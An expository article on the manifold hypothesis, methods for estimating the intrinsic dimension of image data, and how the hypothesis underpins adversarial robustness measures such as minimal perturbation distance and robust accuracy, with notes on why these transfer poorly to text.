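# The manifold hypothesis as a basis for measuring neural network robustness, and its limits for text

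## What does the manifold hypothesis claim?

The manifold hypothesis is the claim that real data with many measured features usually vary in only a few underlying ways, so the data points lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. *Geometric anomaly detection in data* (2019) describes it as a cornerstone of modern data science. Researchers use it to explain why neural networks (programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting many numerical weights) can learn from a manageable number of examples. It is also one of the main justifications for measuring a network's robustness by how far an input has to move before the output changes.

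A greyscale picture of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 brightness values, or a point in a space with 4,096 axes, one per pixel. This space, called the ambient space, contains every possible setting of the pixels. It includes every greyscale photograph anyone could take at that size, but almost none of the pictures in it look like photographs. Choosing each pixel's brightness at random produces static, like the screen of an untuned television.

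A rough count shows how lopsided this is. Suppose a picture passes a lax test if each pixel differs from the one on its left by at most a quarter of the range from black to white. Whatever the left-hand pixel is, a random pixel passes with probability at most one half. There are 4,032 such pairs, so a random picture passes with probability at most $2^{-4032}$, which is less than one in $10^{1213}$. Real photographs fail at sharp edges, but even if the test allows one pair in twenty to exceed this limit, fewer than one random picture in $10^{800}$ passes.

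The pixels in a photograph depend on one another. Roweis and Saul (2000), in *Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction by Locally Linear Embedding*, explain that coherent structure in the world makes neighbouring pixels correlate, and that these correlations confine the observations to a small part of the space. The hypothesis cannot hold where the features are independent of one another, as *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) points out, so it does not hold for static, whose pixels are independent.

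*A Global Geometric Framework for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (Tenenbaum et al., 2000) gives a clear example of high-dimensional data with few degrees of freedom. It uses 698 computer-rendered images of one face, in which only the pose and the lighting vary. Two angles for the pose and one for the light determine all 4,096 pixel values, so the images lie on a three-dimensional surface inside the 4,096-dimensional space.

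### Manifolds, directions and reach

A manifold is a set that looks like flat space of a fixed dimension when seen close up. A circle in the plane is one, because any short arc of it is a slightly bent piece of line. The surface of a ball is another, because a flat map can show any small patch of it. Cayton (2005), in *Algorithms for manifold learning*, gives the usual formal version: every point of a $d$-dimensional manifold has a neighbourhood that some continuous map, with a continuous inverse, carries onto ordinary $d$-dimensional space. A figure eight fails at its crossing. Delete the crossing point and the surroundings fall into four pieces, whereas a line with a point missing falls into two, and no continuous map with a continuous inverse can turn four pieces into two. (Cayton also assumes that a single map covers the whole manifold, and remarks in a footnote that this costs little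 because every smooth, compact manifold has such a map. That is wrong even for a circle, and for the Earth's surface too, which no single flat map covers without a cut.)

The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the data. A bent wire in a room has intrinsic dimension one, since a single number, the distance from one end, locates any point on it. The standard example is the "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up like the cake. It sits in three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is two. Two points on neighbouring layers of the roll can be close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet. Tenenbaum et al. built their method around the distance along the sheet, called the geodesic distance, whereas most robustness measures use the straight-line distance.

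At each point of a manifold, tangent directions run along it and normal directions leave it at right angles. The surface of a ball has two tangent directions at each point (north and east, say) and one normal direction, straight up. In general, a $d$-dimensional manifold in a $D$-dimensional space has $d$ tangent directions and $D-d$ normal directions at each point. The rendered faces have 3 tangent directions, which turn the head or move the lamp, and 4,093 normal directions, which change the picture into something other than a rendering of that face.

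The last of the geometric terms is the reach, which Federer introduced. It is the largest distance within which every point has a single nearest point on the manifold. Take a circle of radius $r$. Its centre is equally far from every point of the circle, so there the nearest point is anything but unique, while any point closer to the circle than that has exactly one. The reach of the circle is $r$. For a general manifold Federer's formula is

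$$\tau = \inf_{p \neq q} \frac{\|q-p\|^2}{2\, d(q-p,\, T_p)},$$

where $p$ and $q$ run over pairs of points on the manifold and $d(q-p, T_p)$ is how far the step from $p$ to $q$ departs from the tangent directions at $p$. Each ratio is the radius of a ball that touches the manifold at $p$ and passes through $q$. On a circle every pair gives $r$. On a flat plane no step departs from the tangent directions, and the reach is infinite.

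Aamari, Kim and colleagues (2017) prove in *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold* that a small reach $\tau$ has two possible causes. Either the manifold somewhere bends as tightly as a circle of radius $\tau$, or it has a bottleneck, where two parts of it come within $2\tau$ of each other. An hourglass-shaped loop with a waist 0.2 wide has a reach of at most 0.1, however gently it curves elsewhere. The reach matters for robustness because a data point moved farther than that from the manifold may no longer have a single nearest real image.

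### Where the idea came from

The modern form of the hypothesis goes back to two papers in the same issue of *Science*, in December 2000. Both present methods for recovering the few coordinates that underlie a set of high-dimensional points. Isomap, the method of Tenenbaum et al., connects each point to its nearest neighbours and estimates the geodesic distance between far-off points by adding up short hops between neighbours. It then places the points in a low-dimensional space so that straight-line distances match the estimates. On the rendered faces, its three coordinates correlated with left-right pose, up-down pose and lighting direction at 0.99, 0.90 and 0.92 respectively.

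Roweis and Saul's method, locally linear embedding, writes each point as a weighted combination of its neighbours, then looks for low-dimensional coordinates in which the same weights still reconstruct each point. It does this without estimating long distances. They tried it on photographs of a face and on words, so text was among its first applications. They represented each of 5,000 words by its counts in 31,000 encyclopedia articles, and the method placed words with similar contexts near one another in what they call a "continuous semantic space". But the continuity is a property of the space the words were put into, and the experiment gives no reason to think that a point halfway between two words is itself a word or means anything.

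Cayton's 2005 survey described the assumption shared by these methods and their successors. He was fairly cautious about it, writing that the extent to which real data sets have this structure was still being explored, with video and image data the most notable positive cases. By 2012, *Representation Learning*, by Bengio, Courville and Vincent, listed it among the general assumptions about the world that a learning program should build in. Their wording is looser than Cayton's, since they describe probability mass as concentrating near regions of much smaller dimension but don't require those regions to be smooth.

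### Four versions of the claim

The difference in wording matters because people use the name "manifold hypothesis" for claims of quite different strength. *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024) observes that researchers have rarely stated the hypothesis rigorously. It also distinguishes the claim that many real-world data sets have this structure, which it calls the global manifold hypothesis. This is a stronger claim than saying the same of one collection of faces.

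The strictest version is that the data lie exactly on one smooth manifold. Cayton poses the problem of manifold learning this way, and the assumption is convenient for proofs, but it rules out noise. A camera sensor adds a small, more or less independent error to every pixel. That error pushes an image in all 4,096 directions, nearly all of them perpendicular to any low-dimensional surface. The strict version is therefore false of photographs, though its defenders would presumably say they didn't mean it literally.

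They usually mean that the data lie near one manifold. The trouble here is that the claim can become empty. Any finite set of points lies on some smooth curve, if the curve may wriggle enough to visit them all, so "near a low-dimensional manifold" says something only with a limit on the wriggling. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, supply the limits. They fix a dimension $d$, a maximum volume $V$ and a minimum reach $\tau$, and ask whether some manifold within those bounds has a mean squared distance to the data below a tolerance $s$. Their algorithm reports one of two things: that a manifold exists if one relaxes all the bounds by a constant factor, or that none exists if one tightens them by the same factor. (In between, both can be true.) The number of samples it needs grows roughly with

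$$\frac{V}{s^2}\left(\frac{1}{\tau^{d}} + \frac{1}{(s\tau)^{d/2}}\right),$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The ambient dimension does not appear, which is the attraction of the hypothesis for learning theory. The intrinsic dimension appears as an exponent. Halving the reach multiplies the first term by 8 when $d$ is 3, and by about a million when $d$ is 20.

A single manifold has the same dimension throughout, and Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, think this is wrong for images. For example, they expect handwritten 8s to vary in more ways than handwritten 1s. They also assume that the data fill the manifold, so the 1s cannot share a higher-dimensional manifold with the 8s and occupy only a thin part of it, like a curve within a surface. Without that assumption, one manifold could contain both digits, but we would learn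 less from it about where real images are.

Their alternative is a union of manifolds, made up of separate pieces whose intrinsic dimensions may differ. In the mathematical sense, a single manifold can also have separate pieces, such as two circles, but they must all have the same dimension. Roweis and Saul had allowed for differing dimensions in a note to their paper, and Medina, Ness and colleagues (2018), in *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis*, consider several manifolds more likely than one for empirical data in general. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) still treats the single manifold as the classic version and the union as a generalisation.

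In the union version, the pieces do not touch. Bengio and colleagues give the intuition that a small move along the manifold tends to preserve the class, while a straight line from one class to another usually crosses a region where data are rare. Brown and colleagues make a similar point about digits. One can probably deform any 2 into any other 2 through a series of acceptable 2s, but the way from a 2 to an 8 passes through shapes that are neither. The argument for basing a robustness measure on the hypothesis relies a good deal on this gap between classes.

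Real data may not always keep such gaps. When Tenenbaum et al. ran Isomap on 1,000 handwritten 2s, they did not expect a constant dimension, and they found a mass of points with several tendrils, each following the exaggeration of an extra stroke or ornament. Because the tendrils are attached to the mass, describing such a shape requires the weakest of the four versions, in which the data lie near a stratified space. This is a space built of manifold pieces that may differ in dimension and may meet. The points where they meet are singularities, meaning points around which the space does not look like flat space of any one dimension. Examples are the crossing of the figure eight and the point where a wire pierces a sheet of paper.

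*A Deep Generative Approach to Stratified Learning* (2026) defines such a space as a finite union of compact manifolds, each with an intrinsic dimension of at least one and less than that of the ambient space. Each manifold has a positive reach, but the union may not, because some points arbitrarily close to a crossing have two nearest neighbours, one on each manifold. Such crossings can arise under quite ordinary assumptions. For instance, if each data point has only a few non-zero features, the data lie on a collection of flat subspaces that all meet at the origin.

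The stratified version allows data to have mixed dimension and singularities, and *Sheaf-Theoretic Stratification Learning from Geometric and Topological Perspectives* (2017) holds that a significant amount of interesting data does. However, most of the tools assume smoothness, and *Geometric anomaly detection in data* describes a shortage of techniques for singular spaces. The stratified version also excludes data that fill the ambient space and, on the definition just given, data that consist of isolated points.

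### Classifiers, small changes and text

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes, such as the ten digits. It computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The decision boundary is the set of points where the two highest scores tie. With two classes and a linear score $w \cdot x + b$, positive for one class and negative for the other, the boundary is the flat surface where the score is zero, and an input $x$ lies at a distance of $|w \cdot x + b| / \|w\|$ from it. In a deep network the boundary is curved, and there is generally no such formula for the distance. In both cases the boundary extends through the whole ambient space, including the vast regions of static that the training data did not cover.

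An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. This can happen with the linear score. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the weights average 0.1 in size, shifting each of the 4,096 pixels by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score reduces it by about 4.1. That may well be enough to cross the boundary, yet a person would hardly notice the change. The definition also depends on someone or something deciding what the right answer is. People rarely disagree about that when a photograph is only faintly altered.

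Defining "slightly" requires a measure of size, and two norms are common. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single pixel. The shift just described has an L-infinity size of 0.01 and an L2 size of 0.64, whereas turning one black pixel white has size 1 in both. The single-pixel change is therefore 100 times larger than the shift in the L-infinity norm, but only about 1.6 times larger in the L2 norm. All points within a chosen distance ε of an input make up its perturbation ball, which is round in the L2 norm and a cube in the L-infinity norm.

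A language model, a network that predicts text, first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model then uses each token's number to look up a vector, called the token embedding, in a table. Bengio and colleagues trace the practice of learning such vectors for words to the neural language models of the early 2000s, and the underlying idea to the 1980s. A model with 50,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers has an embedding space with as many dimensions as the space of the small grey pictures, but only 50,000 points in it correspond to any text.

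The lookup ignores context. If "bank" is a single token, it gets the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The model then passes the embeddings through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new vector at every position using information from the other positions. These vectors are contextual representations, and they differ between the two uses of "bank". They can take far more values than the embedding table has rows because they depend on the whole surrounding text, though the number of texts of any given length is finite.

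Robustness measures designed for images are hard to apply to text even at the first of these steps. A photograph with 0.01 added to every pixel is still a picture that anyone can label, but adding 0.01 to every coordinate of a token embedding will almost certainly produce a vector that belongs to no token. There is then no altered sentence to show a reader and no right answer to compare with the model's output. It is unclear whether a measure built for points on a smooth surface means anything for text. Training may have given meaning to the space between tokens, or the smooth structure may appear only in the contextual representations.

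## What is the evidence that data lie near a manifold?

The usual informal argument for the hypothesis comes from the textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016) and rests on two observations. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) cites both in support of the hypothesis. First, random choices almost never produce real data. Random pixels look like static, and a document of random letters has almost no chance of being meaningful English. Second, real data points have neighbours. If you gradually dim the lights in a photograph, turn an object in it or shift its colours, you get another acceptable photograph, which you can change again in the same way.

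The observation about random choices shows only that real data are concentrated, meaning that they take up a tiny share of the space. Concentrated data need not form a surface. Error-correcting codes, for example, protect messages on noisy lines by adding check bits. In a code with 500 message bits and 500 check bits, only one in $2^{500}$ of the possible 1,000-bit strings is valid. Engineers design the code so that any two valid strings differ by several bits, so no path of small valid steps connects them.

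Besides concentration, a manifold requires that a probable configuration generally have other probable configurations around it, at least in some directions. *The Manifold Perspective on Representation Learning*, a chapter from a draft of the same textbook, states this requirement separately and illustrates it with tangent directions computed from a trained network. Adding a little of any of these directions to an image moves the figure or shifts some ink, and leaves a plausible image. The textbook describes the manifold assumption as approximately right for text as well as for images and sound, but its examples of gradual transformations are all pictures, and for text it gives only the example of random letters.

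Even for images, a list of transformations cannot show that the dimension is low. Each transformation adds a direction in which the data vary, so a list of five shows only that there are at least five such directions. There might be thousands more that nobody has thought of, so the dimension has to be measured.

### Estimating dimension from distances

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced the simplest estimator in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It uses only the distances from each data point to its nearest neighbour, $r_1$, and its second nearest, $r_2$.

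Suppose the data spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional patch around the point. Given that the second neighbour is at distance $r_2$, the first is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of that radius. A ball of half the radius has $2^{-d}$ of the volume. On a curve, then, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first half of the time, while in 20 dimensions this happens about once in a million. In general, the ratio $r_2/r_1$ exceeds a value $\mu$ with probability $\mu^{-d}$. It follows that the logarithm of the ratio averages $1/d$, and the estimate from $n$ points is

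$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i}\right)}.$$

If the logarithms average 0.05, the estimated dimension is 20, and the second neighbour is typically about 5% farther away than the first. An average of 0.04 would give 25, so at these dimensions small errors in the ratios change the estimate considerably. The density of the data doesn't affect the estimate, because both distances are larger by the same factor in sparser data.

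(Facco and colleagues actually obtain $d$ as the slope of a fitted line, and they leave out the 10% of points with the largest ratios. On a heavy-tailed test set of 20 dimensions, leaving them out moved the estimate from 6.05 to 22.16.)

The two-neighbour method tends to underestimate high dimensions because the data are not spread evenly out to each point's second neighbour. Halving the distance between neighbours takes $2^d$ times as many points, or about a million times as many in 20 dimensions. In any realistic sample, then, the neighbours are far away, and the ball around a point reaches across a good part of the data set. On a high-dimensional sphere, for instance, the surface curves back on itself, so the number of points in a ball grows more slowly than the $d$-th power of its radius. The distance ratios then look like those of a lower dimension. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026),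 in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured the effect with samples of 2,500 points. The average estimate was 5.85 for a sphere of 6 dimensions and 9.40 for one of 10, and the shortfall kept growing up to 40 dimensions, the highest they tried.

Other factors push the estimate up. Facco and colleagues got overestimates on cubes and Gaussian clouds, which they attribute to sharp boundaries. Noise has a larger effect. Ong and colleagues placed the 6-dimensional sphere in an 11-dimensional space, and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raised the estimate from 5.85 to 10.23. This is arguably not an error, since noise in every direction does fill the ambient space.

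The dimension the method measures therefore depends on scale. Facco and colleagues run it on subsamples of different sizes and look for a range of sizes over which the estimate stays constant. Smaller subsamples have more distant neighbours, so fine noise matters less. For the rendered faces, whose true dimension is 3, the estimate levelled off at 3.5. For handwritten 2s, it levelled off at 13.4 with 300 to 500 images, and using all of the roughly 1,000 images would have given a higher figure.

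### The dimension of image data

Pope and colleagues applied Levina and Bickel's related estimator to the standard image collections. It compares the distance to a point's $k$-th neighbour with the distance to each nearer neighbour, and the version they use reduces to the formula above when $k=2$. Their estimates usually rise with $k$, so the table gives values for $k=3$ and $k=20$.

| Data set | Contents | Ambient dimension | Estimate, $k=3$ | Estimate, $k=20$ |
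|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 784 | 7 | 13 |
| SVHN | house numbers | 3,072 | 9 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 3,072 | 11 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 3,072 | 13 | 26 |
| ImageNet | larger photographs | 150,528 | 26 | 43 |

They checked the estimator on artificial pictures of dogs. A generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture, made these from 128 inputs, and Pope and colleagues held most of the inputs fixed. The dimension of the pictures cannot exceed the number of inputs left free. With 10 free inputs the estimates settled around 10, as they should. But with 10,000 pictures and 64 free inputs they came out between 20 and about 32, and with all 128 free they were practically the same. (The generator may ignore some of its inputs, so the true dimension could be below 128.)

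A test with noise gives stronger evidence that estimates of dimension can be too low. Pope and colleagues added random noise along 256 directions to the CIFAR-10 photographs, which gives the data at least 256 dimensions. The estimates were 20 to 28, lower than those for ImageNet at the same settings. With noise along 2,560 directions, the estimates were still only 136 to 197. They expected some shortfall because the differences between photographs may still outweigh the noise, and they also suspect that there were too few samples.

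The estimated dimension also depends on the estimator. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues estimated a dimension of 21 with their main method at five neighbours, 11 with the two-neighbour method, 96 with a variant that tries to correct for curvature, and 7 with a method based on distances along a graph. The two-neighbour method also gave MNIST a higher dimension than CIFAR-100, which makes little sense, and they do not trust it on images. Ong and colleagues instead average the logarithm of the logarithm of the ratio, which reduces the effect of extreme ratios, and calibrate the result on Gaussian samples of known dimension. Their estimates for MNIST digits and CIFAR-100 are consistently higher than the two-neighbour method's.

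Relying on any particular number in the table would therefore be unwise, but the claim that images have far fewer dimensions than pixels is much safer. Even if the true dimension of ImageNet were ten times the highest estimate, it would be less than 0.3% of the ambient dimension.

Two experiments support this without depending on neighbour distances alone. Pope and colleagues trained networks to tell artificial pictures of basenjis from artificial pictures of beagles. The networks needed more training pictures to reach a given accuracy when more of the inputs used to generate them were free to vary, but enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side made hardly any difference. Ong and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that squeeze an image through a narrow layer and then rebuild it, on single MNIST digits. A layer as wide as their own estimate of the data's dimension worked about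 as well as any wider one. The two-neighbour method suggested a narrower layer, and the error with that width was about a fifth higher.

Brown and colleagues, who proposed the union of manifolds, examined common image data sets and found that the data fall into disconnected pieces whose intrinsic dimension varies. This is evidence against a single manifold, but not against low dimension. Dimension estimates for separate classes are no more reliable than those for whole data sets. Ong and colleagues report that four estimators put the dimension of individual MNIST digits between 13 and 31, while Pope and colleagues' main estimator gives at most 13 for all ten digits together. These results are hard to reconcile, because the full set should have at least as high a dimension as any one digit.

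For very small pieces of photographs, researchers have identified the surface itself, not just its dimension. Fefferman and colleagues mention a study of many 3-by-3-pixel images. These images are points in a 9-dimensional space, and they lie approximately on a Klein bottle, a closed two-dimensional surface with only one side. Nobody has done anything comparable for whole photographs.

### Images with known geometry

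Natural photographs have no known true dimension or reach, so estimates of these cannot be checked directly. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, therefore built two sets of images whose geometry they could calculate. One set shows a square, an ellipse or a heart that varies in size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. The other shows 20 photographed objects with three kinds of variation. Each image has 4,096 pixels. The images cover a dense, regular grid of settings, so comparing neighboring images gives the tangent directions, which are then used to calculate the curvature, volume and reach.

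Koulakis and Seibold then fitted surfaces to samples of different sizes and measured the largest distance from the true manifold to the fitted one. With flat patches, the error shrank at a rate close to $n^{-1/d}$, ignoring a logarithmic factor, where $n$ is the sample size and $d$ is the manifold's dimension. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many images in 4 dimensions and about 67 million times as many in 26, the lowest estimate for ImageNet. So even if natural photographs lie near a smooth surface, this method is very unlikely to map it.

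The benchmark tests tools more than it tests the hypothesis, because its images lie on manifolds by design. It also works only up to four or five dimensions. Even these manifolds are only approximately smooth. With a fixed number of pixels, very fine steps in position or angle produce aliasing, the jagged artefacts of drawing a shape on a grid, which interfere with calculating curvature.

### Testing the hypothesis itself

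Dimension estimators return a number for any set of points, whether or not the points come from a manifold. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be sure their data resemble a sample from near a manifold. A direct test would settle this, but it has to deal with the fact that a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points.

Any finite set of vectors, including a table of token embeddings, lies on a smooth curve, even if the data have no low-dimensional structure. For example, 60,000 images of static, each with 4,096 pixels of brightness between 0 and 1, can be treated as points and joined in sequence by straight lines. Rounding the corners while still passing through every point gives one smooth curve that contains all the images, although static has no low-dimensional structure.

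The curve is useless for predicting where further data will fall. Two such pictures are typically about 26 apart, so the curve is more than 1.5 million long, but a new picture of static will usually lie more than 20 away from it. Limiting how sharply the curve may bend does not rule it out, because random points in so many dimensions are so far apart that the curve can turn gently, with a radius of roughly 10, without passing close to itself. Ruling it out also requires a limit on its length or, for a manifold of more dimensions, its volume.

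Fefferman and colleagues (2016) build such limits into their test, which assumes only that the distribution of the data fits inside a ball of radius one. They prove that, with enough independent samples, the test is right about the distribution, not just the sample, with any desired probability. With that many samples, any manifold within the limits that fits the sample also fits fresh data nearly as well, so a distribution is unlikely to pass just because a curve can be threaded through the sample points.

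The algorithm places small cylinders in the space, each with a flat $d$-dimensional cross-section that serves as a guess at the local tangent directions. In each cylinder it looks for the smooth sheet that best fits the data. It then patches the sheets together and checks the overall fit. It has to do this for an enormous number of arrangements of cylinders, and the number of arithmetic operations is

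$$\exp\left(C\,\frac{V}{\tau^{d}}\; n \,\ln\frac{1}{\tau}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of samples, $V$ the largest volume allowed, $\tau$ the smallest reach allowed and $C$ a constant that depends on $d$. Consider a modest case with dimension 3, volume 1, reach 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.01 for the mean squared distance. With the unspecified constants set to one, the test needs about 16 trillion samples, and the number of operations is a number with more than $10^{16}$ digits. No computer will ever run it. Medina and colleagues offer something more practical, which repeatedly splits the data and fits flat pieces to the parts, but they present it as a heuristic.

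Besides being slow, the test requires its user to set limits on the manifold's volume and reach, and nobody knows the right limits for photographs. Koulakis and Seibold raise the same objection to guarantees of this kind in general. A negative result would rule out only manifolds within the chosen limits, so the data could still lie near one that is larger or more sharply curved.

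## How does the hypothesis lead to a measure of robustness?

The manifold hypothesis is about where data lie, while a robustness measure is about how a network behaves near the data. Getting from one to the other takes four premises:

1. Data concentrate near a manifold of far lower dimension than the ambient space.
2. The right answer does not change under small steps from a data point.
3. The chosen distance ranks changes by how much they matter.
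4. Every point in the perturbation ball is an input that could occur, or that somebody could present to the network.

Researchers seldom write down all four. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024) come closest to a standard statement in *Post-Hoc Robustness Enhancement in Graph Neural Networks with Conditional Random Fields*. They observe that the theoretical definitions of robustness differ but all assume that adjacent inputs should have adjacent predictions. In *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, Abbahaddou (2025) makes the slightly weaker claim that the great majority of definitions, if not all, share this assumption.

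Unlike premise 2, which is about right answers, this assumption is about the network's predictions. Stable predictions are desirable only where the right answer is also stable. If someone adds a stroke that turns a handwritten 5 into a 6, a network that still outputs 5 is wrong, even though its prediction is stable.

The manifold hypothesis helps to say where the right answer is stable. Data do not occur away from the manifold, so a point there has no right answer of its own. An obvious rule is to give it the answer that belongs to the nearest point on the manifold. Suppose that images of different classes are always at least 4 apart in the L2 norm, as they might be if the classes lie on separate pieces with gaps between them. An image that moves by less than 2 is still nearer to its starting point than to any image of another class, so the rule gives it the original answer. On this reasoning,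 the largest sensible ε is half the gap between the classes. (A small reach may leave a point with several nearest images, but within this distance they all have the same class.)

*Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explicitly connects the manifold hypothesis to robustness. Starting from the hypothesis, it takes an older technique for learning functions that are smooth along the data surface and uses it to train networks whose output is stable around each example. But smoothness along the surface does not imply stability in directions that leave it. Those directions matter only if inputs can leave the surface, which is premise 4.

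### Justifying the ball without a manifold

Many authors never mention a manifold. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* that most earlier work on adversarial risk treats the data as filling the ambient space. Researchers usually justify the perturbation ball on the grounds that people cannot see the difference. For example, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) explain the limit ε in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* as a way to ensure perceptual similarity. If nobody can tell the altered photograph from the original, both have the same correct label, regardless of where the data lie.

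This argument drops premise 1 and keeps the other three. The distance now has to match human perception, and someone has to be able to present the altered image, which an attacker who can edit the file can certainly do. For very small changes to photographs, this argument is arguably a better justification than the manifold hypothesis.

The argument from imperceptibility gets weaker as ε grows. Stutz and colleagues use an ε of 0.3 in the L-infinity norm, on images whose pixels run from 0 to 1. A change of nearly a third of the brightness range is plainly visible, so "perceptual similarity" must here mean that people can still recognise the image. The manifold hypothesis also suggests a reason why networks fail on such small changes, which imperceptibility does not.

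### The smallest perturbation, and data on a line

The most direct measure is the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the output. For a classifier with scores $f_1, \dots, f_K$, it is

$$\Delta_{\min}(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \arg\max_k f_k(x+\delta) \neq \arg\max_k f_k(x)\}.$$

The measure is a distance, so a value of 0.5 means that every change to the input shorter than 0.5 leaves the output unchanged. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, set the measure to zero where the classifier is already wrong, and take the average over the data distribution as the classifier's true global robustness.

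A line in the plane is the simplest example of how the manifold relates to robustness. Suppose all the data lie on the horizontal axis, where $x_2 = 0$. The positive class occupies $x_1 \geq 0.5$ and the negative class $x_1 \leq -0.5$, with the class boundary halfway between them. A classifier computes $x_1 + k x_2$ and outputs the sign. It classifies every data point correctly for any $k$, because $x_2 = 0$ for all the data.

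The boundary, however, tilts as $k$ grows. The distance to it from the nearest positive point, $(0.5, 0)$, is

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1+k^2}},$$

which is 0.5 for $k=0$ and about 0.05 for $k=10$. In the second case, the shortest step across the boundary moves the point by only 0.005 along the line and by 0.0495 away from it. Someone who has to stay on the line must still travel 0.5, for every $k$.

Training does not correct this, because the weight $k$ contributes $k x_2$ to the score, which is zero for every training example whatever the value of $k$. So $k$ keeps its random initial value unless a separate penalty on large weights shrinks it.

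A weight of 10 may look contrived, but with many normal directions small weights have the same effect. Suppose that the line lies in a space with 10,000 normal directions and that the classifier gives each of them a weight of 0.1. The distance from the nearest point to the boundary is then

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1 + 10{,}000 \times 0.1^2}} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{101}} \approx 0.05,$$

exactly as for $k=10$. The shortest step changes each normal coordinate by about 0.0005. In the L-infinity norm, the many small weights are much worse than the single large one: the distance is about 0.0005 for the former and 0.045 for the latter.

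The example combines two explanations of adversarial examples that Huang (2026) describes in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*. The linear explanation is that small changes to many coordinates add up. The boundary-tilting explanation is that the boundary lies close to the data because of its angle to them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers a newer hypothesis, that attacks succeed because the set of inputs a network assigns to a concept has far too many dimensions. In the plane, each class's data are one-dimensional, but the region the classifier labels positive is two-dimensional.

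Whether the classifier with $k=10$ is worse than the one with $k=0$ depends on premise 4. If inputs never leave the line, the two give the same answers, and the figure of 0.05 describes an error that cannot occur. If a noisy sensor or an attacker can push inputs off the line, their robustness differs tenfold.

### Robust accuracy

Most published comparisons use a fixed ε and count. The robust accuracy on $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with right answers $y_i$ is

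$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k f_k(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and as 0 otherwise. It returns a percentage. The adversarial risk that Zhang and colleagues use is the other side of the same coin, the probability that the ball around a random data point contains an error.

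Nobody can try every point in a ball, so researchers search for a bad one. Stutz and colleagues look for the perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon,$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the network has little confidence in the right answer. Their attack starts at a random point in the ball and computes which small change would raise the loss fastest. It takes a step that way, moves back into the ball if it has left it, and repeats, for up to 40 steps from each of five starting points. It stops as soon as the predicted class changes. If it never does, a better attack might still succeed, which is why attacks can only estimate robust accuracy from above. The usual remedy is to combine several attacks. Li and colleagues describe AutoAttack, an ensemble of this kind, as the state of the art.

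Stutz and colleagues report the attack success rate, which they calculate using only the images that the network classified correctly before the attack. If a network classifies 95% of clean images correctly and an attack succeeds on 40% of those, its robust accuracy is 57%.

The choice of ε can decide which of two networks looks more robust. Suppose every input to network A has a smallest perturbation of 0.5, while for network B it is 0.2 for half the inputs and 2 for the other half. At an ε of 0.3, A has a robust accuracy of 100% and B has 50%. At an ε of 1, A has 0% and B still has 50%. The average smallest perturbation is 0.5 for A and 1.1 for B, so B looks more robust by that measure.

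All these measures depend on the worst point in the ball. Abbahaddou and colleagues focus instead on average robustness, which is how well the network does over the whole neighbourhood. The two can differ greatly in high dimensions. For the classifier with 10,000 small weights, a step of length 0.05 in the worst direction changes the output at the nearest data point, while a step in a random direction needs a length of about 5 to have a one-in-six chance of doing so. Robustness to random noise is therefore a poor guide to robustness against an attacker, and vice versa.

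### Lower bounds and guarantees

A network whose scores change slowly cannot switch classes within a short distance. To make this precise, let the margin $m(x)$ be the score of the predicted class minus the highest other score. If the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance everywhere within a radius $R$ of the input, then

$$\Delta_{\min}(x) \ge \min\left(\frac{m(x)}{L},\, R\right).$$

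The number $L$ is a local Lipschitz constant, essentially the steepest slope of the margin in that neighbourhood. In the line example, we can take the margin to be $x_1 + k x_2$, whose slope is $\sqrt{1+k^2}$ everywhere, so the bound gives the exact distance. In a deep network, the slope varies from place to place, and the steepest slope is hard to find.

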